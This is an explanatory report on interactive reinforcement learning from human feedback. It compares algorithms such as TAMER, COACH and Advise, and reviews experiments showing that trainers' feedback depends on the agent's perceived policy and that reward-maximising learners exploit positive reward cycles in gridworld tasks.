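# Interpreting human feedback as policy-dependent signals instead of reward

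## What a trainer's feedback could mean to a learning agent

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person, called the trainer, teaches an agent (such as a robot or a character in a simulation) by reacting to what it does. The trainer writes no code and need not be able to perform the task. Instead, the trainer gives evaluative feedback, which is a positive, negative or zero signal about something the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists buttons, speech, gestures and recordings of brain activity among the channels researchers have tried. The idea is older than the chatbots that now depend on human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the training method behind those chatbots, places two of the algorithms below, TAMER and COACH, among the method's forerunners.

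In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog on a grid of tiles. The dog had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider marked from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "do nothing", to praise and treats. The experimenters coded the slider's position as a number between −50 and 50.

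Suppose a trainer leaves the slider at 25 after the dog's first step. The dog could treat the 25 as reward and raise its estimate of how much praise this step brings in the long run. It could ignore the size of the number and record one vote for "this step is correct". Or it could keep no record and just become slightly more likely to take the same step next time. All three are workable algorithms, but their results diverge as training goes on, mainly because, as MacGlashan and colleagues found, trainers judge the same step differently depending on how the dog has been behaving.

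### States, values and advantages

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. A state s is the agent's situation, here the tile the dog stands on. An action a is something the agent can do there. A transition function T(s′|s,a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s,a,s′) assigns a number to each such move. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now is worth 8.1 now, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters. The reward function stays the same while the agent learns, and most of the trouble with human feedback starts with this property.

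An agent's policy, π(s,a), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In the standard reinforcement learning problem, the agent looks for the policy that maximizes discounted reward. When a person trains the agent, the program has no built-in reward function. The trainer has a target policy in mind, the behaviour the agent should end up with, and the agent has to infer it from the feedback.

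Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, use honey to explain the difference between reward and value. Eating honey is rewarding. Opening the jar is not, but it has value because it leads to eating honey. Values therefore have to be consistent with one another in a way that rewards do not. If the jar has no other use, it makes no sense to value opening it highly but put a low value on reaching into it. But someone who cannot digest lactose may enjoy ice cream and then feel sick, and the good reward does not contradict the bad one that follows.

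The value of a state, V, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. The action value, Q, is the same expectation for an agent that takes one particular action now and follows its policy afterwards. Each is defined through the other:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(s,a) · Q^π(s,a)

Q^π(s,a) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ · V^π(s′)]

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The superscript π indicates that both values depend on the agent's policy and can change when the policy does.

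The advantage is the gap between them:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

An action's advantage measures how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state. Because V is the average of the Q-values weighted by the agent's action probabilities, the advantages in any state, weighted by the same probabilities, add up to zero. So if an agent always takes the same action in some state, that action's advantage is zero, however good or bad the action is.

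The optimal advantage, A*, uses the best possible policy as the yardstick:

A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

Here V*(s) is the value of the best available action, so A* is zero for that action and negative for any worse one. A* does not change as the agent learns.

All these quantities assume a reward function, but a trainer with a slider has not written one down. Calling feedback an estimate of an advantage is therefore a claim that people have a rough sense of how well things will turn out and compare it with what they expected of the agent. Trainers also cannot inspect the agent's policy directly. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that in practice the trainer estimates it by watching the agent act.

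### From a number to a change in behaviour

One family of learning algorithms stores action values; Q-learning, the standard example, keeps them in a table. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent then mostly picks the action with the highest entry.

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly. The agent stores parameters, in the simplest case one preference per action in each state, and a formula converts the preferences into probabilities. After an action, the update moves the parameters in the direction that makes that action more probable, by an amount proportional to some score of how well things went. A negative score moves them in the opposite direction, and a score of zero leaves them unchanged.

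The score can come from a second component. In an actor-critic algorithm the actor is the policy and the critic is a running estimate of V. The critic compares what it predicted before a step with what it predicts after it:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the dog's current tile at 5, and the dog takes a step that earns no reward but lands it on a tile the critic values at 8. With no discounting, the error δ is +3. The step went better than expected, so the actor raises its probability, which lowers the probabilities of the other steps. If the critic's estimates are accurate, the average δ for an action equals its advantage. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues, builds on this by replacing the critic with the trainer's feedback.

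TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) takes a different approach. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) assumed that the trainer has a function H(s,a), which gives the feedback for each action in each state. The agent learns a model of H from the feedback by supervised learning and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up future feedback because, as a University of Texas at Austin project page explains, the method is based on the intuition that a trainer's signal can already be a complete judgement of long-term desirability. In the terms above, TAMER sets the discount factor to 0. When the trainer gives no feedback, the model does not change, since the trainer may have looked away or may have been satisfied and left. Knox and Stone wrote that H is not an exact replacement for a reward function,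 and the agent uses predicted feedback as an action value, but surveys tend to group TAMER with methods that treat feedback as reward. Knox and Stone also suspected that H changes during training, since trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. They had not tested this, but they chose a learning method that could adapt to a changing function.

### Four readings of the same signal

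The algorithms in this field differ mainly in what they take the 25 on the slider to mean. There are four main answers:

- Feedback is a reward, and the agent should act so as to collect as much of it as possible over time.
- Feedback is a message about intent, and the agent should infer which target policy would lead a person to send it.
- Feedback is a label, which marks the action just taken as optimal or not, with some chance of error.
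- Feedback is an advantage, an estimate of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

The reward reading is the obvious one because it lets the programmer use any standard algorithm unchanged. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, it has worked for a software agent in an online chat room and for controlling a prosthetic arm. The message reading comes from psychology. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with the older view that people teach by handing out incentives. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses the label reading in an algorithm called Advise, which counts the "right" and "wrong" verdicts on each action and converts the counts into a probability that the action is optimal. COACH uses the advantage reading.

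The message and label readings are similar, since a label is a very short message. They differ mostly in the scope of the inference. Advise infers the best action separately for each state, while the learner that Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe evaluates whole candidate policies against the entire history of feedback, and can start with a belief about which policies a teacher is likely to want.

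Only the advantage reading, in its standard form, lets feedback depend on the agent's current policy. V^π changes with the policy, so the same action in the same state can have a positive advantage at one point in training and a negative one later. Neither a reward function nor a label marking an action as optimal depends on what the agent usually does. In the message model of Ho, Cushman and colleagues, the probability of a piece of feedback depends on the state, the action and the target policy, but not on the learner's current policy. A message could still depend on the current policy, since a teacher can mean "better than last time" and a learner could in principle allow for that. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction between the two best-known algorithms: TAMER treats feedback as independent of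 the current policy, while COACH treats it as dependent on that policy.

Later work has moved towards treating feedback as changeable, though some of it still estimates a reward function. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) has the agent estimate a reward function from feedback and optimise it, but conditions each piece of feedback on a "feedback state", which includes how tired or knowledgeable the person is and the state of the agent's model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review, lists shifting feedback among the things that change during training. It also notes that the classical guarantee that auxiliary rewards leave the best policy unchanged applies to fixed signals of a particular mathematical form.

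### Two names that each mean two things

Griffith and colleagues first used "policy shaping" as the name of an algorithm. Here it means the family of methods that, like Advise, treat feedback as evidence about which action is optimal. MacGlashan and colleagues use the same term for a practice of animal trainers and behaviour analysts, in which the trainer praises an imperfect action because it improves on what the learner did before, then criticises that same action once the learner has moved past it. The two meanings are nearly opposite, since a trainer labelling optimal actions would never deliberately praise an imperfect one. This report calls the training practice "rewarding improvement" from here on. Najar and Chetouani use "policy shaping" for any method that applies advice directly to the policy, a definition that also covers COACH.

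*An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* (Celemin and Ruiz del Solar, 2019) presents a different method also called COACH, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Its trainer tells the agent to increase or decrease an action's magnitude, for instance to push harder or less hard, which indicates both that the action was off and which way to correct it. Because this feedback is corrective rather than evaluative, the question of whether it is a reward or an advantage hardly arises. "COACH" below always means the algorithm of MacGlashan and colleagues.

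### Three ways home

One example will serve for comparing the readings. A dog stands at a garden gate and its trainer wants it in the house, quickly and without damage to the garden. At the gate it has three actions:

| Action at the gate | Action value, Q |
|---|---|
| Through the flowerbed | 0 |
| Along the long path | 6 |
| Along the short path | 10 |

The values represent the task as the trainer sees it, in arbitrary units, and the dog does not know them. The target policy is to take the short path every time.

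To keep the arithmetic easy, we assume that the dog already acts optimally everywhere except at the gate, and that none of the three routes leads back to the gate. An action's value normally depends on what the agent does afterwards, so it changes as the agent learns. Here the dog has nothing left to learn after it leaves the gate, so the values stay at 0, 6 and 10 throughout training.

How often the dog picks each route does change, and this changes the value of standing at the gate. If the dog takes the long path with probability p and the short path with probability q, that value is 6p + 10q. It is 0 for a dog that always tramples the flowers and 10 for one that always takes the short path. Taking the long path is worth 6, so it is better than what the first dog usually does and worse than what the second usually does.

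## Experiments showing that feedback changes with the agent's behaviour

Only a particular kind of experiment can show whether a real trainer would praise the first dog for taking the long path and scold the second for doing the same.

Policy-independent feedback is a function f(s,a) of the state and action alone, so both dogs get the same response when they take the long path from the gate. Policy-dependent feedback is a function f(s,a,π) that also depends on the agent's policy, so the two dogs can get different responses. MacGlashan and colleagues say that how strongly a trainer rewards or punishes an action may depend on how often the agent would normally choose it. One of their co-authors, Wang (2020), gives a school example in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*. A student who usually gets Cs may be very happy with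 a B, while a student with an A+ average may feel bad about it.

To tell policy-dependent feedback from reward, an experimenter has to keep the state and action the same and change only what the agent did beforehand. Watching one trainer over a long session is not enough. An agent takes different actions as it improves, so its average feedback would shift even if the trainer followed a fixed function f(s,a). The trainer may also get tired, bored, or better at using the slider.

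Feedback of this kind could still be written as f(s,a) if the state included the agent's whole history, and it would then count as policy-independent by definition. But f(s,a) would no longer be convenient, because the agent would have to learn a separate response to the same step for every possible history.

### One step after three different histories

The virtual-dog study of MacGlashan and colleagues was built around such a comparison. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The grid, which Wang describes in more detail, had two rows of five tiles. The dog started on the second tile from the left in the bottom row, the yellow goal was at the right-hand end of that row, and the two green tiles lay in between. Three routes matter:

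- A "bad" dog walked right, straight through the green tiles, and reached the goal in three moves.
- A "good" dog went up, along the top row and down again, which takes five moves.
- An "alright" dog first stepped left, away from the goal, and then went up and round, which takes seven.

These are close relatives of the flowerbed, the short path and the long path.

The experimenters randomly assigned participants to three groups and told them that earlier training had already made their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. They also showed each participant examples of the dog's behaviour before the training began. Each participant then trained the dog for three episodes and gave feedback after every move. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, whatever feedback it had received. The "bad" group therefore saw their dog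 improve, the "alright" group saw no change, and the "good" group saw their dog get worse, though all three groups judged identical behaviour in the third episode.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback on a single move, the step left that opened the third episode. This is the best moment to compare because until then, all the trainer knows about the dog comes from the history the experimenters chose. After that step, the trainer has also seen the dog do something new or, in the steady group, the same thing again.

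| Condition | First two episodes | Final episode | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The researchers first tested whether feedback in each condition differed from zero, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on ranks and does not assume that responses follow a bell curve. Feedback was above zero in the improving condition (Z = 1.71, one-sided, p < 0.05) and below zero in the steady condition (Z = −3.15, two-sided, p < 0.01) and the degrading condition (Z = −2.33, one-sided, p < 0.05). Feedback also differed across the three conditions (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). In pairwise Mann–Whitney tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the improving group differed from both other groups (both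 p < 0.01), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably.

The evidence that trainers responded differently to the same step is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that feedback changes sign, from praise to criticism, is weaker because it depends on feedback in the improving group being truly above zero. A Z of 1.71 gives a one-sided p of about 0.04, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues had planned the one-sided test and had a reason to expect positive feedback, so the result is legitimate, but it is only just below the usual 0.05 threshold.

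The medians show more clearly what people did. If the marks on the slider were evenly spaced, as on the similar slider Ho and colleagues used, "praise" was at 25 and "scolding" at −25, so the typical trainer gave the step almost exactly "praise" when the dog was improving and almost exactly "scolding" when it was steady. But trainers in the improving group disagreed. Half of them gave about 24 or more, and since the mean was only 9.8, the other half must have averaged below zero. Some trainers evidently scolded a dog for walking away from the goal even though it had just stopped trampling the green tiles.

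Another odd result is that trainers did not punish a dog that had got worse more than one that had been mediocre all along. On average, they punished the consistently mediocre dog more, which counts against any account in which a bigger drop in performance brings a harsher response, although the difference could easily be noise.

Neither MacGlashan and colleagues nor Wang say how many people took part in their accounts of the study, but the published statistics allow a rough estimate. In the steady group, the mean is about 0.74 standard deviations from zero, which would take around 18 people to produce a Z of 3.15. The same calculation gives about 15 people for the improving group and 20 for the degrading group. It assumes a simpler test than the one used, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher, perhaps up to 25 per condition. Groups of this size are large enough to detect a gap as large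 as the one between 24 and −23.5, but too small to settle whether −18.3 and −10.8 are really different.

A small study is still enough to refute the assumption that feedback depends only on the state and the action, because that is a general claim and one good counterexample disproves it. The study cannot establish how often, or how strongly, people give policy-dependent feedback in tasks other than this one grid.

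It is also unclear which part of the dog's history the trainers were reacting to. People in the steady group had already given feedback on this step twice and watched the dog repeat it, so some of their scolding may have been exasperation with a dog that doesn't listen. People in the improving group had just watched the dog walk across the green tiles twice, and almost any other step might have looked good after that. Either reaction would make feedback depend on how the agent has behaved, so a function f(s,a) of only the current state and action could not describe it. But a trainer could react in these ways without having anything like an estimate of the dog's policy.

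### Praise that fades over days of training

Ho and colleagues ran two longer experiments, 2a and 2b, to see what happens to feedback once an agent has learned its task, which three short episodes cannot show. Each participant trained one dog from beginning to end, whereas in their first experiment every move came from a different dog, so there was no history. The dog moved on a three-by-three grid, with the start at the bottom left, the house at the top right and a garden covering the four tiles at the bottom right. The correct route was up, up, right, right. Participants gave feedback on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (treats), with praise at 0.5.

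In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained the dog for eight "game days". Each day lasted six steps, or fewer if the dog reached the house sooner. The researchers scripted the dog's moves using an error rate ε, the probability of a wrong move at each step. The rate was 1 on the first two days, 0.45 on the third, 0.1 on the next two, and 0 on the two after that. On the eighth day, the researchers had the dog walk in a loop back to its starting tile to test whether trainers would reward a circle. Every participant saw the same moves, however they used the slider.

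They do not seem to have noticed. Ho and colleagues had told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog would later perform alone, and afterwards asked them how responsive it had been. The average rating was 3.45 out of 5, and nobody chose the lowest answer, "not responsive at all".

As the dog improved, people praised its correct steps less. Praise for the three steps before the final one into the house fell by about 0.034 per day (p < 0.001). On the last day it was still 0.65, between the values for "good dog" and a treat. People also gave more praise for steps closer to the house.

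Experiment 2b gave 41 new participants a longer course, because two perfect days might have been too few for praise to fall to zero. The dog's error rate was 1, 1, 0.55 and 0.1 over the first four days, and then it performed perfectly from day 5 to day 11. On day 12 it walked the loop. Praise fell slightly faster than before, by about 0.047 per day, and reached 0.43 on day 12, just under the mark for "good dog" but still well above zero (p < 0.001). At that rate, praise would have taken at least another week of game days to reach zero. The preference for steps closer to the house was no longer significant.

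So trainers gradually praise less but are slow to stop. This decline alone does not show that feedback is policy-dependent, because everyone saw the same improving dog and there was no comparison group whose dog stayed bad. The dog's skill increased with the number of days worked, so either could have reduced the praise.

### Tapering or tiredness

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues had seen feedback dwindle long before. *Cobot* (2001) describes their software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met to chat. Cobot suggested topics, introduced users to each other and started word games, and any user could reward or punish it. Over five months it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Its average reward fell over that time.

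A fixed f(s,a) predicts the opposite, because an agent that learns what people like should take more of the actions they reward, and its average reward should rise. Isbell and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that people's tastes drift. LambdaMOO users prized novelty, and a feature that was exciting when it appeared could later irritate them. The second is that users stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished, because they saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish the occasional mistake.

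For the second explanation, Isbell and colleagues point to two of Cobot's most dedicated trainers. User M, who gave 594 rewards and punishments, liked a word game called a roll call, and the policy Cobot learned for them chose roll calls with a probability of 0.99. User S preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot learned that preference too, though less sharply. Both users gave feedback less often over the months. Isbell and colleagues call this strong evidence, but that seems overstated for two people without a comparison. User M got what they wanted, but may also have grown tired of rewarding roll calls.

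MacGlashan and colleagues note that behaviour analysts learn to use diminishing returns, which means gradually praising a good action less as the animal comes to perform it reliably. An earlier version of their paper explains that this leaves the trainer with less and less to do and removes the need for a separate moment when training ends and normal life begins. A decline in praise can therefore be a deliberate teaching strategy. However, praise also declines in much the same way when a trainer gets tired, and MacGlashan and colleagues concede that fatigue could explain the decline seen in earlier work.

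Their own study avoids this problem because fatigue can only shrink praise and punishment towards zero, by making people respond less often or leave the slider near the middle, where it started on every trial. Fatigue gives a trainer no reason to move the slider to "scolding" for a step that they would have praised when fresh.

Fatigue is also unlikely to explain the difference in feedback. Because the routes differ in length, participants had given 6 responses in the improving condition, 10 in the degrading condition and 14 in the steady condition by the time of the crucial step. The groups are not perfectly matched, but giving eight more responses on a slider is unlikely to change feedback from positive to negative.

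Fatigue may still have affected feedback in the longer experiments. The trainers in Experiment 2b gave around sixty responses each, and boredom may well explain some of the decline in their praise. But the dog study shows that trainers adjust their feedback to the agent's behaviour even when fatigue cannot be the cause, which makes it more likely that trainers in the longer experiments did so too.

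In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tried to change how engaged trainers were. Their participants trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. MacGlashan and colleagues list this work among the reports of tapering feedback, but its statistical tests compare groups of trainers and do not address a decline over time.

In the first of two experiments, 27 people knew that the agent was learning from them, while 30 believed that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback equally often throughout, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. Believing that they are teaching therefore seems to have little effect on how often people give feedback. The team's leading guess had been that teachers would cut their feedback sharply once the agent played reasonably well.

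The second experiment tested more directly whether fatigue explains why trainers give less feedback. Knox and colleagues built an agent that made worse moves whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. These moves should prompt more feedback if the trainer had cut back because the agent was doing well, but not if the trainer was only tired. One comparison group trained an agent that always made the move it rated best, and another trained an agent that misbehaved on a schedule copied from a different trainer.

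Across all participants, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play decently, the 10 with the reactive agent gave feedback more often than the 16 whose agent always made its best move, but only at p < 0.1. There is a reason to look at this subset, since bad moves only stand out in an agent that usually makes good ones. But the result is at most weak evidence, because the group is small and was selected for its results, and because Knox and colleagues measured how often people responded, not whether the same move earned praise or criticism.

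A relapse would better distinguish a tired trainer from one who responds to the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent performs perfectly for a week and then starts making mistakes again. A tired trainer should respond to the mistakes as weakly as to everything else, while a trainer who follows the agent's behaviour should scold the mistakes firmly and go back to praising correct steps more warmly. Experiment 2b included such a relapse on day 13, after the loop, when the dog's error rate went back up to 0.55, but Ho and colleagues report no analysis of the feedback from that day.

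### The policy that trainers infer

The form f(s,a,π) is also slightly inaccurate, because trainers have to estimate π. Writing f(s,a,π̂) would be more accurate, where π̂ is the trainer's estimate, based on the moves so far and anything else the trainer has heard about the agent.

In the dog study, the dogs followed a script, so training did not change their policy. The groups differed in what people believed about the dog, and these beliefs came from a label, a few examples and two episodes. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore conclude that trainers choose positive or negative feedback depending on their perception of the learner's behaviour.

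At the end of each game day, participants in Experiments 2a and 2b rated the dog's current ability, and from the second day on they also rated how much it had improved since the day before. Ho and colleagues compared these ratings with the true values, taking 1 − ε as the dog's ability, and found the estimates quite good in one respect and mediocre in another.

| Average correlation with the true value | Experiment 2a | Experiment 2b |
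|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Improvement since the previous day | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The figures for 2b cover only the first five days, when the dog's ability was still changing. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 conference report on Experiment 2a by Ho, Littman and colleagues, had given a much higher correlation for improvement, 0.85. The claim that people track improvement well is therefore now less well supported than the claim about ability.

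The correlations for ability are impressive, but they show that ratings rose and fell with the dog's true ability, not that the ratings were accurate. The dog also went from hopeless to flawless within a few days, in large jumps, which is an easy pattern to follow.

Improvement is harder to judge, and Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more moves before they can update their view of it. A statistical reason to expect this is that improvement is the difference between two estimates, so errors in either one affect it. For example, the correct route has four steps, so a dog with an error rate of 0.1 gets through a whole day without a mistake with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. On those days, a trainer cannot distinguish it from a dog that never makes mistakes.

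Praise may keep falling after the dog has become perfect partly because the trainer is still updating their estimate of the dog's policy. If feedback depended only on the true policy, it should have levelled off on day 5 of Experiment 2b, when that policy stopped changing. But after one perfect day the trainer cannot tell skill from luck, and each further perfect day is more evidence of skill. Fatigue would produce the same slow decline, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

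Feedback can even change sign when the trainer infers the wrong policy. Suppose the dog at the garden gate has just learned to take the short path nine times out of ten and the long path otherwise. Standing at the gate is now worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The long path is worth only 6, so a trainer who knew the dog's policy would mildly criticise the dog for taking it. But a trainer who had only seen this dog in the flowerbed would put the value of the gate near 0, and would happily praise the dog for taking the long path.

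Trainers can also underestimate an agent. Many learning agents explore by sometimes trying an action they do not rate highest to learn more about it, but the trainer sees only a bad move. The Tetris agents that Knox and colleagues made misbehave are an extreme case, because each had a model of its trainer's feedback that could identify better moves and deliberately chose worse ones. To someone watching the screen, such an agent seems to have become worse at Tetris, and any feedback that depends on the trainer's estimate of its ability will reflect that apparent decline.

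## Rewards and punishments as messages about the intended behaviour

Ho and colleagues set out two rival hypotheses about how people teach with rewards and punishments. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they expect the learner to collect as much reward as it can, so they try to make the target policy the one that earns the most reward. If they use it as communication, they expect the learner to work out what they want. Suppose parents give their two-year-old candy for using the toilet. Under the first hypothesis, they hope he will conclude that the toilet is a good way to get candy. Under the second, they hope he will conclude that using the toilet must be correct, because they gave him candy for it.

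Both hypotheses concern what teachers expect, perhaps without ever putting it into words. How dogs and children really learn is a separate question.

### A learner for each hypothesis

Ho and colleagues wrote down a model of the learner that each kind of teacher would have in mind. The reward maximiser puts feedback f in the place of reward, and its action values assume that it will collect as much as it can afterwards:

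Q(sₜ,aₜ) = fₜ + max E[γ·fₜ₊₁ + γ²·fₜ₊₂ + …]

In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning is one way to learn these values, but the argument below applies to any algorithm that finds the highest-reward policy.

The action-signalling learner starts with a set of candidate target policies and uses Bayes' rule to judge which of them the teacher has in mind. After a history h of states, actions and feedback, its belief in a candidate π* is

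P(π*|h) ∝ P(π*) · ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ|sᵢ,aᵢ,π*)

The prior, P(π*), is the probability the learner assigned to that policy before it received any feedback. Each factor in the product is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would have responded to step i as this teacher did. The sign ∝ means that the learner rescales the results so that its probabilities add up to one. In each state, it then takes the action it considers most likely to be the intended one.

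In this model, the probability of a piece of feedback depends only on whether the action matches the one π* prescribes. For feedback f on a scale from −1 to 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−βf)) if the action matches and 1/(1 + e^(βf)) if it doesn't. Ho and colleagues set β to 2. "Good dog" counts as 0.5, which gives 0.73 for a correct step and 0.27 for an incorrect one, so it favours "correct" by about 2.7 to 1. A biscuit counts as 1 and favours "correct" by about 7.4 to 1. Feedback of 0 gives 0.5 in both cases, so it favours neither.

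Multiplying these ratios adds the feedback in their exponents, so two praises and one scolding for the same step leave the learner with the same belief as a single praise. The learner therefore keeps a running total for each step, much as a reward maximiser might, but it uses the total only as evidence about that step and never goes somewhere to earn praise again.

The prior determines whether feedback on one tile changes the learner's beliefs about other tiles. Ho and colleagues tried a uniform prior over all 2,592 policies that the grid allows, one for every combination of moves on the eight tiles outside the house. Under this prior, feedback on one tile gives no information about the others, and the learner is similar to Advise, which also treats each state separately. Their other prior included only the 398 policies that would be best under some assignment of −1, 0 or 1 to each tile,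 so feedback on one tile also changes the learner's beliefs about the rest.

### Positive reward cycles

If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners behave the same way. They can behave differently when the learner can return to a state it has already visited. A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that brings the learner back to its starting state with a net gain in feedback.

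The three-by-three grid from the longer dog experiments, where the correct route is up, up, right, right, contains several possible loops. Suppose a teacher says "good dog" for every correct step and "bad dog" for every incorrect one. The dog goes up, up and right, which earns three praises and puts it next to the house. It then takes two steps down through the garden and is scolded for each. Next it steps left, out of the garden and back to the start. Leaving the garden is correct, so the teacher praises it. After six steps, the dog has four praises and two scoldings, a net gain, and it can repeat the loop.

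Whether the loop beats going home depends on how much the dog cares about the future. Suppose that entering the house earns a biscuit:

| Discount factor γ | Value of going straight home | Value of walking the loop for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.08 | 2.04 |
| 0.99 | 2.46 | 17.0 |

The dog with γ = 0.9 narrowly prefers going into the house, while the more patient dog never goes in. A dog that interprets the same feedback as a signal about which actions are correct goes in either way, because the feedback marks every step on the route as correct.

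Ho and colleagues prove that a fixed pattern of feedback that contains a positive reward cycle cannot teach a reward maximiser the target policy. The proof is short because they define a cycle more strictly here, as a loop that yields more reward than the target policy. A reward maximiser ends up with the policy that yields the most reward, which in this case is not the target. Under the looser definition, a loop needs only a net gain in reward, which at γ = 0.9 would not be enough to keep the dog out of the house.

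A teacher can remove a cycle by rewarding the steps on the way less or by punishing the detour more. If the dog received two shocks in the garden instead of two scoldings, the six-step loop would earn a total reward of zero. If the teacher gave nothing until the dog entered the house, the dog would collect no praise on the way.

### The inference from cycles to communication

The argument of Ho and colleagues has four premises:

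1. People choose feedback to suit the kind of learner they think they are teaching.
2. People who expect a reward maximiser avoid positive reward cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them.
3. People who expect the learner to look for a message have no reason to avoid cycles, which do such a learner no harm.
4. People create positive reward cycles and keep them.

If all four are true, people do not expect the learner to maximise reward. We can conclude that they expect it to look for a message only if there is no third possibility, and Ho and colleagues say that their two hypotheses are not the only ones. For example, these experiments did not test the advantage reading.

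Premise 3 follows from the model of the action-signalling learner, and premise 4 comes from what the experiments measured. Premise 2 is the doubtful one, because it assumes that people can spot a cycle.

### Feedback on isolated steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 people each trained a school of 24 dogs. Each dog made a single move, and together the moves covered every possible step on the grid. Ho and colleagues then combined the responses into loops. Feedback on the six-step loop described above summed to 1.20 on average (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61), close to the 1 that an idealised teacher would give. They also calculated the highest-reward policy for each participant's feedback, and with γ = 0.99 that policy revisited a tile for 38 of the 39 participants. In an earlier conference report on the same experiment, they found only one participant whose feedback looked designed for a reward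 maximiser.

Slider positions might not reflect how good or bad participants thought the feedback was for the dog, so the researchers also asked whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing at all. Of the 39 participants, 35 said the dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises, which is what the six-step loop gives. Ho and colleagues combined such answers with the slider responses and concluded that 36 of the 39 had "knowingly" produced at least one of five loops.

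It is a bit strong to say that participants knowingly rewarded the dog for walking in loops. They chose feedback for each step and separately judged that a dog would like a certain total, but nobody asked them whether a dog would walk a loop to get it. For the shortest loops, back and forth between two path tiles, the analysis did not use the preference answers. It only required that both steps had earned positive feedback, and some participants praised any step onto a path tile, whichever way the dog was heading.

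The slider also mixed shocks and biscuits, the classic tools of conditioning, with spoken comments such as "good dog" and "bad dog". People might have used one end of the scale as an incentive and the middle as a comment. In Experiment 1b, 40 people used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and another 40 used one with only verbal feedback, from harsh scolding to strong praise. Of these, 36 people produced a cycle with the physical scale and 35 with the verbal scale. The sizes of the responses did not differ detectably between the groups. The physical-scale result is more informative, because incentives should have come most naturally there.

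### Six learners and their teachers

The dogs in Experiment 1 could not exploit their teachers, because each dog took one step and disappeared. In Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, the learner changed its behaviour in response to feedback, so a teacher who had created a cycle could see the learner exploit it. Each experiment had 180 participants, and each participant trained one of six learners for ten game days of up to ten steps. Participants expected a bonus based on how well the learner would later perform alone.

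Two of the learners were action-signalling, one with each of the priors described above. The other four were reward maximisers. Two were model-free, learning the value of each step by trial and error, as Q-learning does. The other two were model-based, so they knew the layout of the grid and could plan ahead. In each pair, one learner started with neutral expectations and the other optimistically assumed that untried steps would bring high rewards.

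In 3a, the learner was a dog. 20% of the time, it took a random step instead of the one it thought best. This made its behaviour harder to follow, so the dogs in 3b always took the step they currently thought best. In 3c, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to walk to the bathroom without getting mud on a white carpet, and participants could only scold or praise him.

Before running 3a, Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check that the task could be taught. One type of teacher rewarded the learner only for reaching the house by the path, and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards. This taught all six learners. The other type praised each correct step and punished the rest, which worked mainly for the two action-signalling learners. Ten days were therefore long enough to teach a reward maximiser, so if human teachers failed to do so, there would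 have to be another reason.

People taught every kind of learner to keep mostly to the path, but the learners differed in how often they reached the door quickly. Ho and colleagues counted a day as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps, the minimum being four. In all three experiments, participants with action-signalling learners succeeded more often than those with reward maximisers (p < 0.001 each time). The reward maximisers tended to stay on the path collecting praise.

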